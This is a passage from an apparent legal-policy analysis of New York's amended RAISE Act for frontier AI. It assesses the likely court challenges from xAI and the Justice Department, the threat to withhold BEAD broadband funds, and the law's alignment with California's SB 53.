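On the day the government joined, the parties asked the court to pause the case. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on 27 April. He barred Weiser from enforcing the law, or opening an investigation, over anything that happens up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. Such an injunction would block the law while the case continued. The order also covers any replacement that Colorado enacted in the same legislative session.

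Colorado had agreed to the pause, and Chung said nothing about whether the law was constitutional. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* describes the pause as a federal court blocking enforcement, which makes it sound like a defeat for the state.

Colorado replaced the law on 14 May with a much narrower one, SB 26-189. xAI has until 28 days after the state finishes writing rules under the new law to request its injunction and, if necessary, amend its complaint. By 16 November the docket showed no such request. The only activity since April was a lawyer's withdrawal in October.

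Colorado backed down within three weeks of the department joining the case, but the department's intervention was not the only cause. Weiser and Governor Jared Polis had both criticised the law, and legislators had already postponed it. New York's leaders have shown no similar doubts about the amended RAISE Act.

#### Which arguments would work against New York

| Argument against Colorado's law | Who made it | Force against the RAISE Act |
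|---|---|---|
| It makes companies discriminate to avoid unequal results | Justice Department | None, because the act does not regulate unequal results |
| Its diversity exemption permits discrimination | Justice Department | None, because the act has no such exemption |
| It compels speech | xAI | Some, mainly against published risk assessments |
| It regulates and burdens out-of-state business | xAI | Some, mainly for developers of open models |
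| It is too vague | xAI | Little |

Only the government's two arguments do not apply to New York's law. A developer could still object that New York treats companies differently based on revenue, but courts readily accept such distinctions in business regulation. That objection would not give the department a right to join the case, because the 1964 law covers discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The department would have to ask the judge for permission to join or just file a statement of interest.

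Hochul's objection that the June text was vague would not help a challenger much, because the amendment was partly meant to fix the problem. The amended law contains some loose terms, such as "materially increased catastrophic risk". But courts tolerate more uncertainty in business rules with civil penalties than in criminal laws, and a developer would struggle to argue that it doesn't understand the thresholds it wrote for its own framework.

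Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* predicts that the task force will challenge laws including SB 53 under the First Amendment, on the theory that a model's outputs are speech. That theory fits disclosure laws poorly, so a challenger to SB 53 or the RAISE Act would have to argue that the law regulates the companies' own speech.

### The suits over state climate laws

Trump had already told the Justice Department to sue states over a whole area of policy before the December order. In April 2025 he ordered the Attorney General to act against state climate measures, and within weeks the department had sued Michigan, Hawaii, New York and Vermont. The department's results so far suggest that a presidential order can lead to lawsuits quickly but does little to help the department win them.

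In the Michigan and Hawaii cases, the department tried to stop the states from suing oil companies over climate damage. Judge Jane Beckering dismissed the Michigan case in January 2026. She found that the dispute was not ripe, meaning it was too early for a court to decide, and that the government had not established standing, according to *Federal Court Dismisses Lawsuit Seeking to Block Climate Action* (Michigan Attorney General's Office, 2026). The department had argued that a sovereign government need not meet the normal requirements for showing hardship, but Beckering found no binding authority for that exemption (Shuchart, Petrillo and colleagues, *United States v. State of Michigan*, 2025).

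Judge Helen Gillmor reached a similar result in Hawaii in April. She wrote that the government's injury depended on "multiple layers of unpredictable future events", according to an extract in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Judge Dismisses Trump DOJ’s Bid to Block Hawaii Climate Lawsuit*. The government declined a chance to amend its complaint, so she dismissed the case for good. On 4 May the Justice Department sued Minnesota over the state's own case against oil and gas companies, according to Jones Day's *Federal Court Dismisses Government's Attempt to Block Hawaii's Climate Lawsuit* (2026).

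New York's case is a closer comparison because it concerns a law the state had already enacted. The Climate Change Superfund Act of 2024 sought $75 billion from fossil-fuel companies, based on their share of past emissions. In May 2025, the department sued the state, Hochul, James and New York's environmental commissioner in Manhattan. In a brief this April, it argued, among other things, that the law violates the Commerce Clause and interferes in foreign affairs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Endangerment Repeal is Irrelevant to NY Superfund Suit, DOJ Says* (2026).

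On 31 August a court struck the law down in a different case, which twenty-two states and several industry groups had brought in another federal district in New York. Judge Brenda Sannes held that the Clean Air Act preempts the law, relying on a 2021 Second Circuit decision about New York City's suit against oil companies, according to Sidley's *Federal Court Strikes Down New York’s Climate Change Superfund Act* (2026). The Justice Department had supported the challengers with a statement of interest and at oral argument, ESG Dive reported. Two challenges to Vermont's similar law, one of them brought by the department, were still undecided when Gravel2Gavel's *Federal Court Strikes Down New York’s Climate Superfund Act* appeared.

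A federal suit over the RAISE Act would be less speculative than the ones in Michigan and Hawaii, because the act already sets out the duties and the date they begin. The government would still have to show that those duties injure it. Judge Sannes could draw on the Clean Air Act and a binding precedent, but a judge in an AI case would have no comparable statute or precedent.

Companies do not have to sue under their own names, because a trade group can generally sue for its members if at least one of them could have sued alone. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups were among the challengers in the New York climate case. Other states would find it harder to challenge the RAISE Act, because it does not regulate them.

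### What xAI lost by waiting in Minnesota

On 7 May 2026, Minnesota enacted a ban on AI tools that "nudify" pictures of people, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. Only one legislator voted against it. xAI, which offers the image generator Grok Imagine, sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, and asked for emergency relief two days later.

Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI's request on 31 July. He noted that xAI had waited nearly three months and reasoned that such a delay "suggests that harm is not immediate" (*Order*, 2026). He agreed to consider a preliminary injunction on a faster schedule than usual.

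The Justice Department filed its statement of interest on 18 August. According to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*, the department took no position on the injunction but objected that the ban goes further than federal laws on sexual imagery. Its example was an AI-generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, which Minnesota's ban might cover but federal law would not. The department could not make the same comparison in New York without a federal law on frontier-model safety.

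Frank refused the preliminary injunction on 4 September. He wrote that a company that truly feared irreparable harm "would have acted more quickly" (quoted in Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). He also found that the public interest strongly favoured the state. He did not decide whether the ban violates the First Amendment, so xAI can still win the case. It appealed the same day, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, and Frank then declined to suspend the ban during the appeal.

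The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, had reasoned similarly in February. It refused to block the state's ban on election deepfakes because a legislator had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

### The timetable in New York

| Law | Signed | xAI sued | Start date | Result so far |
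|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2013 | September 2024 | 29 December 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Judge refused to block it |
| Colorado's SB 24-205 | May 2024 | 9 April 2026 | 30 June 2026 (planned) | Agreed pause, then replacement |
| Minnesota's nudification ban | 7 May 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 1 August 2026 | Judge refused to block it |
| Amended RAISE Act | 27 March 2026 | No suit found | 1 January 2027 | None |

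xAI waited 81 days to challenge Minnesota's ban. More than eight months have already passed since Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act, so a developer that asked for a preliminary injunction now would have a longer delay to explain.

Frank's decision does not bind judges in New York, but the Second Circuit also treats delay as a sign that there is no emergency. In *Citibank v. Citytrust* (1985), a trademark case, it overturned a preliminary injunction because Citibank had waited more than ten weeks to seek it after learning of its rival's plans. A developer would argue that even a short loss of First Amendment rights is irreparable. That is often a good argument, but xAI's request in Minnesota failed even though it also had a First Amendment claim.

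The developer could add that it was waiting to see how New York would apply the law, since the registration portal and James's enforcement unit date only from November. That might excuse a late challenge to something new in the registration forms, but not to the framework, the transparency reports or the 72-hour deadline, which have been in the statute since March. If the oversight office later adds a publication requirement, a developer could challenge it promptly without having to justify the earlier delay.

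A developer also could not easily argue that a lawsuit before November would have been too early. Under *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), a plaintiff can challenge a law before anyone enforces it if the threat of enforcement is credible. James had been signalling her intentions since at least September, when she asked workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices through a confidential portal, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reported that her new unit will investigate potential harms as well as enforce state AI laws. Cristy Phillips leads the unit, which is still hiring.

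Frank, on his faster schedule, took 37 days to rule on xAI's request. If a large developer sued on Monday 14 December and asked for a preliminary injunction the same day, a ruling at that pace would come on 20 January, nearly three weeks after New York's law takes effect. The developer would need either an emergency order or an agreement with the state, like Colorado's, to avoid registering by 1 January.

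A large developer that refused to register while it waited would take a risk. The daily fine would be trivial, but without a registration the developer could not lawfully offer its frontier models in New York. If it registered and published its framework, it would struggle to show that a few more months of compliance would do irreparable harm.

The Justice Department would face the same objection if it asked for a preliminary injunction, since it has known about the law at least as long as the developers have. It moved much faster in 2018, when it sued California over its net neutrality law within hours of the governor signing it. California agreed not to enforce that law for a time, and the department dropped the case in 2021 without winning a ruling.

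Delay matters much less to the final outcome. Sannes struck down New York's climate law about 20 months after the state enacted it. A developer could sue in 2027 and seek a final judgment, or it could wait until James sues and then argue in its defence that the RAISE Act is unconstitutional.

### Why developers might choose not to sue

No covered company appears to have explained publicly why it has not sued, but cost is probably one reason. A company that already complies with SB 53 could spend more on a serious constitutional case than on a year of the extra work New York requires.

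A suit could also embarrass leading developers, who made safety commitments to the White House and would have to tell a judge that publicly describing their safety arrangements is an intolerable burden. To prove the burden, a developer might have to hand over internal records of its safety work, which could reveal more than the RAISE Act requires it to publish. A vague complaint about the industry would probably not be enough. In the California case, Judge Jesus Bernal criticised xAI for its "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

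A company that sued alone would pay for the case and take the public criticism, but its competitors would also get a useful precedent if it won. If it lost in the Second Circuit, every developer would have a harder time challenging the next New York law, which might be more demanding.

The smaller frontier developers have even less reason to sue, because the act sets no fines for them. That might also make it harder for them to show a credible threat of enforcement.

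xAI is the obvious exception, having challenged three state AI laws in less than a year. But its challenge to California's training-data law is still before the Ninth Circuit. It loses little by waiting for that decision, since it has probably already missed its best chance of a preliminary injunction in New York.

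## Federal money as pressure on New York

As of early December 2026, a year after Trump signed the order, New York does not appear to have lost any federal money over the RAISE Act. The Commerce Department seems to have published neither its list of "onerous" state AI laws nor the notice that would deny broadband money to the states listed. If it published both and named New York, the state could lose up to about $377 million.

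Developers would still have to obey the RAISE Act if New York lost the money. Congress can make states choose between federal money and their own laws, within limits set by the Supreme Court. A federal agency acting only on the President's instructions has much less power to do so, so New York would have a strong argument against the broadband condition. But it might struggle to get a court to consider that argument, because Congress sharply restricted lawsuits over the broadband programme.

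### How a listing would cost New York money

The process starts with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who must publish a list of state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. Representatives Evans and Langworthy asked him in February to include the RAISE Act. The order covers "existing" state laws, and Hochul signed the act eight days after the order, but Lutnick could reasonably read "existing" to mean laws that exist when he publishes the list.

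A listing has no legal effect on a state law, but it may lead to a lawsuit by the AI Litigation Task Force. The order also requires the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, to issue a notice making listed states ineligible for non-deployment funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". If federal law does not allow the exclusion at all, the order does not require NTIA to impose it.

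New York might not be able to recover the broadband money by promising not to enforce the RAISE Act. The Federal Register text makes a state with a listed law ineligible for the BEAD funds, and it mentions a non-enforcement promise only in the separate instruction about discretionary grants. Unless NTIA's notice offered easier terms, New York would have to repeal or rewrite the act, or persuade Commerce to take it off the list.

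### The sums involved

Congress created BEAD in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it. NTIA's *BEAD Restructuring Policy Notice* (2025) required states to redo their plans. States had to pick the lowest-cost bids and drop the programme's earlier preference for fibre, as StateScoop's *NTIA delays releasing guidance on how states can use ‘nondeployment’ BEAD funds* explains. The cheaper plans left about half the money unspent.

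| | All states and territories | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Original allocation | $42.45 billion | $664.6 million |
| Left after network building | About $21 billion | $377.4 million |

The New York figures come from NTIA's *BEAD Final Proposal New York Overview* (2026), which uses data from 4 December 2025 and warns that the figures may change. The state plans to spend the other $287 million connecting more than 58,600 homes and businesses, according to Telecompetitor's *New York details its $542M broadband plan, including $287M in BEAD awards*.

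The $377.4 million is probably the most New York could lose from BEAD under the order. NTIA now intends to use some of the national remainder for another round of network building. Any money New York spent in that round would be deployment money, which the order does not require NTIA to withhold.

The state would notice the loss, since the original rules let it spend leftover money on telehealth, cybersecurity, workforce training and similar uses. But the sum is a one-off equal to about 0.15 per cent of New York's $254 billion budget for the fiscal year that began in April 2025.

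### The missed deadlines

Shortly before Trump signed the order, NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, said she expected states to be able to spend what they had saved, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*. The order gave Commerce until 11 March 2026 to publish the list and the funding notice.

On 6 March, Roth postponed the guidance on how states could spend the money and which states might be ineligible, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). She said the agency needed time to review comments, including 188 written ones. In late April, Axios reported that Commerce had not completed or announced the list or the funding rules.

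On 30 June, Roth gave a House subcommittee a new date for the guidance, "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). On 3 September, NTIA invited proposals for more network building and left other uses of the money to "subsequent guidance". Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) mentions no AI condition. On 4 September, the agency said that more guidance was not coming right away, according to Neenan's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026).

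States were still waiting for the money on 30 September, when six senators, two of them Republicans, pressed Lutnick and Roth to release it (Keith (2026), *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). There is no sign that Commerce has published the list or an AI funding condition since.

The delay is a poor way to punish AI regulation because it holds up money for every state, including those without AI laws. Two Republican senators, Roger Wicker and Shelley Moore Capito, have proposed the SUCCESS for BEAD Act, which would require NTIA to pay states in full. *BEAD Non-deployment Complications*, a post on the broadband consultant's blog POTs and PANs, says the bill is seen as a way to negate the order. The bill does not appear to have become law.

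### What Congress can demand in return for money

The Supreme Court treats a federal grant to a state as something like a contract. The state has to know what it is agreeing to, and Congress cannot surprise it with new conditions afterwards. In *Pennhurst State School v. Halderman* (1981), a resident of a Pennsylvania institution for people with intellectual disabilities sued to enforce a "bill of rights" that Congress had put in a grant statute. The Court refused to enforce it because Congress had not made clear that states accepted those duties when they took the money.

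A condition must also relate to the purpose of the grant. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld Congress's decision to withhold 5 per cent of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21, including South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer. The condition was related to the grant because different drinking ages encouraged young people to drive across state lines to drink, and safe travel is one of the main purposes of highway spending.

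The Court found a condition coercive for the first time in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). Congress had expanded Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, and states that refused the expansion risked losing all their existing Medicaid money, which was more than 10 per cent of a typical state's budget. Chief Justice John Roberts called the threat "a gun to the head" and contrasted it with *Dole*, where South Dakota had stood to lose less than half of one per cent of its budget.

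Those disputes were about what Congress had written into a statute. The BEAD condition would come from a presidential order and an agency notice, so New York could argue that Congress never authorized it. The Ninth Circuit accepted a similar argument in *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), about an earlier order to withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration enforcement. Federal lawyers pointed out that the order told officials to act only as the law allowed. The court held that this wording did not save the order, because its plain aim was to withhold money without Congress's permission.

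### Whether the broadband law allows an AI condition

The 2021 statute gives NTIA no express power to penalize states for their AI laws. It divides most of the money by a formula based on how many locations lack adequate service. Before a state can receive its full allocation, NTIA must approve its proposals, deciding whether the proposed use of the money is permitted, serves the public interest and carries out the programme's purposes. StateScoop's report that the law entitles states to their full allocations is therefore slightly too strong.

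The phrase "public interest" probably gives the administration its strongest argument under the statute. NTIA could argue that subsidizing a state that holds back AI is against the public interest. But the phrase refers to what the state will do with the money, and a digital-literacy course in Buffalo is just as useful whether or not New York makes OpenAI publish a safety framework.

Another difficulty is that NTIA's award terms, the *General Terms and Conditions* (2025), give the statute precedence over any other document that can't be reconciled with it. The statute would therefore override an AI clause that contradicted it. None of the section headings in the November 2025 edition mentions AI.

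The same terms do restrict state regulation of broadband. NTIA's *BEAD Subgrantees* (2026) explains that each state agrees not to enforce price controls or net neutrality rules against internet providers that receive BEAD money. NTIA reasons that such rules threaten the finances of the projects it funds. Whatever its merits, this policy is clearly connected to broadband, because a price cap reduces the income of the company building the network.

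An AI condition would have a much weaker connection to the broadband programme. Trump told NTIA to explain in its notice how fragmented AI regulation endangers BEAD projects and the AI applications that rely on fast networks, perhaps to strengthen that connection. The agency could argue that people will have less use for fast internet if state laws slow the development of AI. That argument is quite indirect for a law that makes a few large developers publish documents and report incidents. Still, the Supreme Court has never struck down a funding condition for being unrelated to its programme, so New York could not count on winning this point.

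New York could argue that it lacked clear notice of an AI condition because it submitted its plan to NTIA before Trump ordered one. NTIA would answer that the state has not yet received the leftover money and is free to refuse it. New York's best reply would be that Congress itself must give the notice. In *Texas Education Agency v. Department of Education* (2021), the Fifth Circuit held that an agency's regulations could not supply clarity that the statute lacked.

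New York would probably lose if it argued that the threat to its federal funding was coercive, because it can manage without 0.15 per cent of one year's budget. That is a smaller share than South Dakota stood to lose in *Dole*.

### The 2020 ruling against New York

Federal lawyers would rely on *New York v. Department of Justice* (2020), which New York lost in the Second Circuit. The Justice Department had added immigration conditions to a policing grant that Congress distributes by formula. The conditions required states, among other things, to certify that they complied with a federal law on sharing immigration information and to tell federal officials when they were about to release certain prisoners. New York, six other states and New York City sued, and a trial judge initially ruled for them.

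The Second Circuit reversed that decision. The grant statute did not mention immigration, but it required applicants to certify that they would comply with "all other applicable Federal laws", report information the department reasonably required and coordinate with affected agencies. The court held that those general terms authorized the department's conditions, but the First, Third, Seventh and Ninth Circuits ruled against the department on similar conditions.

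The decision weakens New York's position because it shows that an agency may not need explicit permission for every condition it adds. NTIA could ask a court to read "public interest" just as broadly. But the policing conditions helped federal officials carry out immigration statutes, and Congress has passed no equivalent statute on frontier AI. A state can also promise to obey all applicable federal laws while enforcing the RAISE Act, which violates none of them.

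### Rulings since 2025

New York has since had more success in Rhode Island, where it joined other states in two challenges to immigration conditions on federal money. In *California v. Department of Transportation* (2025), Chief Judge John McConnell blocked a requirement that states help with immigration enforcement to receive transport money. He found that the requirement was unrelated to the grants' purposes, such as maintaining roads and bridges, and that Congress had not authorized it.

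Judge William Smith reached a similar result in *Illinois v. FEMA* (2025), which concerned emergency-management and other homeland-security grants. He found the conditions vague and unrelated to many of the programmes. He also found them coercive, because states depended on the money for disasters and had already included it in their budgets.

These rulings support New York's arguments about authority and relation to purpose. They don't bind judges elsewhere, and the finding of coercion would be hard to apply to leftover broadband money, which New York has not been able to spend.

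A 2026 case suggests that New York can get a court order quickly when the federal government stops paying for something urgent. In February, after New York and New Jersey sued, Judge Jeannette Vargas in Manhattan temporarily ordered the Transportation Department to release money for a rail tunnel under the Hudson. But that dispute was about a freeze on existing funding rather than a condition on new money, and construction was about to stop. New York would find it harder to claim an emergency over BEAD funds, which it has been waiting for since 2025.

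### Where New York would have to sue

New York could not take a BEAD dispute to the federal court in Rhode Island, because the 2021 law gives the federal trial court in Washington exclusive power to review NTIA's decisions under the programme. The law also exempts those decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which states normally use to challenge federal agencies. The Washington court must uphold NTIA's decisions unless it finds something like fraud, corruption, bias or misconduct.

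The Second Circuit's 2020 decision would not bind a judge in Washington, which helps New York. But the narrow standard of review hurts the state much more, because a condition can exceed NTIA's authority without being corrupt.

New York would argue that the restriction does not cover constitutional claims, since the Supreme Court expects Congress to be very clear before it bars courts from hearing them. But New York's strongest argument on the merits is that Congress never authorized the condition, and a judge might treat that as a statutory claim. In *Global Health Council v. Trump* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington refused to let aid groups turn a dispute over whether officials had followed spending statutes into a constitutional one. New York would therefore do better to emphasize its arguments about clear notice and relation to purpose, which rest on the Constitution.

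### Conditions on other federal grants

The order tells other agencies to consider AI conditions on their discretionary grants, where officials choose who gets the money. This could eventually matter more than BEAD, although the main federal payments to New York, such as Medicaid, are not discretionary. Agencies do not need to wait for the Commerce list, because the instruction covers any state AI law that conflicts with the order's policy.

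No agency appears to have announced such a condition for the RAISE Act. If one did, New York could challenge it under the Administrative Procedure Act, would have a wider choice of courts, and would be wise to sue before accepting the grant. In *NIH v. American Public Health Association* (2025), the Supreme Court sent challenges to cancelled research grants towards a specialist court for claims against the government, but left in place a trial judge's ruling against the policy behind the cancellations.

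An agency might instead favour states without AI laws when it scores applications for competitive grants, which would be harder to challenge. In *City of Los Angeles v. Barr* (2019), the Ninth Circuit let the Justice Department give extra points to applicants for such a grant, for policing, if they agreed to help with immigration enforcement. New York would also find it difficult to prove that it had lost a grant because of its AI law.

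If a federal agency offered New York a grant in return for a promise not to enforce the RAISE Act, the state official who signed the agreement might not control enforcement. Attorney General Letitia James brings the cases for the main penalties, and voters elect her separately from the governor. NTIA's broadband clause deals with this by binding the state and "any agency, instrumentality, or subdivision thereof", and an AI clause would need similar wording.

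James might still object that an official cannot suspend a statute by signing a grant agreement. A promise not to enforce the law would also leave developers' duties in place. Unless the promise also covered past violations, a company that ignored the law for three years might be sued when the grant ended.

### Whether the threat changed what New York did

The funding threat has had no visible effect on New York's AI policy. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump made the threat, and signed the amended version in March, 16 days after Commerce missed its deadlines. Since then the state has staffed its oversight office and opened registration. No public statement appears to connect any of these decisions, or the terms of the amendment, with broadband money. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that other states were increasingly regulating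 AI despite the threat.

New York has also resisted pressure from NTIA over its broadband price cap for low-income households, which conflicts with the existing BEAD condition on price controls. Hochul promoted the cap and the federal grant in the same press release on 27 April. Within days, NTIA began circulating a warning to internet providers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA to BEAD Winners* (2026). A state spokesperson responded that providers "must follow all applicable laws", including the cap. The conflict was still unresolved in May because New York had not signed its agreements with providers.

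California accepted $1.4 billion in federal broadband money on 3 November but insisted that it would stand behind its net neutrality law, Johnson (2026) reported in *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*. The state's utility regulator wrote to Commerce that the conditions were vague and did not override state law. The administration gave the letter little weight, according to Neenan (2026) in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*.

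New York could try the same approach if an AI condition took the form of a promise, though it might have to repay the money. The approach would not work if NTIA simply refused to pay states on the list. Hochul would then have to choose between a definite sum and a particular law, a choice she has not yet faced because of Commerce's delays.

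## Aligning with California: its legal effect and its purpose

Rewriting the RAISE Act to match California's SB 53 made it harder to challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause or for vagueness than the June text. It also made the act easier to challenge under the First Amendment, because the duty most likely to fail that challenge, publishing assessments of catastrophic risk, came from SB 53.

Industry pressure for a single standard explains the change better than the threat of a federal challenge, which was probably not why Hochul asked for it. She proposed her rewrite two days before Trump signed the order, and neither she nor the bill's sponsors appear to have mentioned legal protection in public. The version she finally accepted was also stricter than California's law on incident reporting, a subject the order singles out.

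### The three texts compared

The table covers the terms that could matter in court.

| | June text | SB 53 | Amended law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same as SB 53 |
| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's outputs | Covered above a cost threshold | No special rule | No special rule |
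| Required link to New York | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | No equivalent clause | Same as June text |
| Dangerous models | Ban on deployment if the risk is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Outside audits | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Harm threshold | 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | Same as SB 53 |
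| Results of risk assessments | Developer keeps test results on file | Large developer publishes a summary | Same as SB 53 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Registration and fees | None | None | Both |

Accounts disagree about whether the act requires audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists a yearly independent audit among the act's duties. But legislators removed that requirement before they passed the bill in June, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The requirement appears in an earlier print of the bill, S. 6953-A, published by the New York State Senate. Representatives Evans and Langworthy relied on the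 Assembly's "A" print, which may be why they complained about mandatory audits.

The lower harm threshold makes the amended law slightly broader, though no legal claim is likely to depend on the difference. A risk that a model will contribute to 60 deaths counts under the amended law, but would not have counted under the June text unless the damage also reached $1 billion.

### How alignment affects each legal claim

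| Claim against the law | Effect of aligning with California |
|---|---|
| Existing federal law overrides it | Almost none |
| It discriminates against out-of-state companies | None |
| It regulates conduct outside New York | Weakens the claim |
| It burdens commerce far more than it benefits New Yorkers | Weakens the claim slightly |
| It is too vague | Weakens the claim |
| It compels speech | Strengthens the claim |
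| The Justice Department can sue in its own name | None |
| Washington can withhold money because of it | None |

#### Federal law

Neither version of the act conflicts with a federal statute, so aligning with California made little difference to preemption, but it did remove one possible source of future conflict. Under the June text, when the Commerce Department let Anthropic's withdrawn models return on 1 July 2026, New York could have argued in court that they were still too dangerous to release. Federal lawyers would then have had a concrete federal decision to defend. The amended law does not let New York keep a model off the market for being dangerous.

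The clause that lets New York accept a federal standard for incident reports also comes from California. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes the clause as an attempt to avoid duplicate or conflicting duties.

#### Conduct outside New York

A judge could have read the June text's ban on dangerous models as covering only deployment in New York. The ban would then have resembled California's ban on selling certain pork, which survived in *Ross*. But the earlier print defined "deploy" to include using a model as well as offering it to others. If the June text kept that definition, New York could arguably have barred a San Francisco company that served New Yorkers from using its own model in its own offices. The amended law lets the company decide whether to use a model or offer it to others, as long as it follows its own framework.

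New York's best defence against a Commerce Clause challenge predates its alignment with California. It is a clause limiting the law to models with a presence in New York, which the sponsors put in their bill before the legislature voted in June 2025. MultiState thinks this clause, which California's law lacks, could help New York's law survive such a challenge.

Alignment also narrowed the law's reach abroad. The June text covered models made by "knowledge distillation", or using a larger model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. In a Transformer article on the governor's attempt to turn the RAISE Act into a copy of SB 53, Lapowsky wrote that this provision was meant to keep companies such as China's DeepSeek within the law. Courts are stricter with state laws that affect foreign trade. In *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), the Supreme Court struck down a local tax on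 Japanese shipping containers, partly because the country needs to speak with one voice in foreign commerce.

A law written partly with Chinese developers in mind would have invited that argument. The amended law can still apply to them. A conglomerate such as Alibaba has well over $500 million in revenue and would have the law's main duties if it trained a large enough model and offered it in New York.

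#### The burden on commerce

A company that already complies with SB 53 will have had a year's practice when New York's law takes effect. In the earlier cost estimate for a Californian developer, about 89 per cent of the extra cost comes from three requirements that California does not impose: the 72-hour deadline, the registration and the share of the office's costs.

Developers would also have to register and pay fees in every other state that copied these requirements. In *Healy*, the Supreme Court told judges to ask what would happen "if not one, but many or every, State adopted similar legislation". *Ross* narrowed *Healy*, but a challenger would still quote that line.

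A developer could publish the same framework for all fifty states if they all adopted California's text word for word. But if they also adopted New York's registration and fee, the company would owe $26.25 million a year at the assumed $525,000 per state, or about 2.6 per cent of its revenue. This weakens New York's case but probably wouldn't defeat it, because courts have upheld many state licensing schemes with similar cumulative costs.

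#### Vagueness

The June text required "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risk, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. A developer could fairly have asked how a court would apply those words to a technology with no settled safety standards. Under California's approach, the court would apply thresholds the developer itself wrote, which makes a vagueness claim much weaker.

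#### Compelled speech

Aligning the RAISE Act with California's SB 53 made its First Amendment problem worse. The June text required large developers to publish their safety protocols, including how they tested their models. But they only had to record the test results and keep them for as long as the model was deployed plus five years, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended law follows SB 53 in requiring them to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and a judge could treat these disclosures as forced opinions.

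The ban on false statements probably became broader too. In the earlier print, it covered only *knowingly* false or misleading statements, and only those in or about the required documents. The version in S. 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026) has neither limit, so a chief executive's careless remark to a newspaper could now violate the ban.

Copying California also lets a challenger argue that New York does not need to compel anything. As Lapowsky points out, the largest developers already owe the same duties in California, so repeating them in New York is largely redundant. Anyone in New York can already read the frameworks that companies post online to comply with SB 53. If a court applied intermediate or strict scrutiny, New York would have to explain why those disclosures are not enough. It could answer that its attorney general cannot enforce California's law and that California might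 repeal it. Both are good answers, and a company could hardly claim much injury from having to keep the same framework online.

The shared wording creates another risk for New York if a developer challenges SB 53 first in the Ninth Circuit, where recent rulings on risk reports favour the developer. If the developer won, it could cite the decision in New York. The Second Circuit would not have to follow it, but New York's lawyers could no longer distinguish the two laws by their text, as they could have with the June version.

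#### Lawsuits and funding

Alignment does not affect whether the Justice Department can show an injury of its own, but it may make companies less likely to sue. Phillips-Robins and Singer report that the rewrite was widely seen as a concession to the technology industry, and they infer that many companies will not lobby hard to abolish the rules. A developer would also struggle to get a preliminary injunction against having to publish documents that it has been publishing in California since January.

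Resembling SB 53 does not protect New York's law from being put on Lutnick's list of onerous laws either. SB 53 became "a top target in Washington" as soon as Newsom signed it, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. A leaked draft of the December order named it as an example of a burdensome state law.

Phillips-Robins and Singer note that the signed order no longer mentions SB 53 and conclude that neither state's law still seems to be a main target. Levi and colleagues expected the Commerce Department to present the two laws as the start of a patchwork. Without the department's list, it is hard to know who was right. The order's text supports Levi and colleagues, since it targets disclosure and reporting duties without exempting states whose laws match.

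### Whether two large states become a national regulator

Adopting the same rules helps large states answer complaints about a patchwork of laws, but it opens them to the charge that they are governing the whole country. In *Adam Thierer Testimony*, written for a hearing on national AI strategy, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute says that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation." Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, accuse legislators in California, Colorado, Illinois and New York of imposing their will on the other states.

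People who welcomed the alignment made similar claims about its reach, which a federal lawyer would quote. Hochul wrote on X that New York was "setting the national standard". Julie Samuels, who runs the industry group Tech:NYC, said that if New York matched California, "we've just created a national standard, which is what the country needs", according to Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025).

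Their prediction is plausible. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), developers tend to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, as many companies did with Europe's privacy law, instead of running separate systems.

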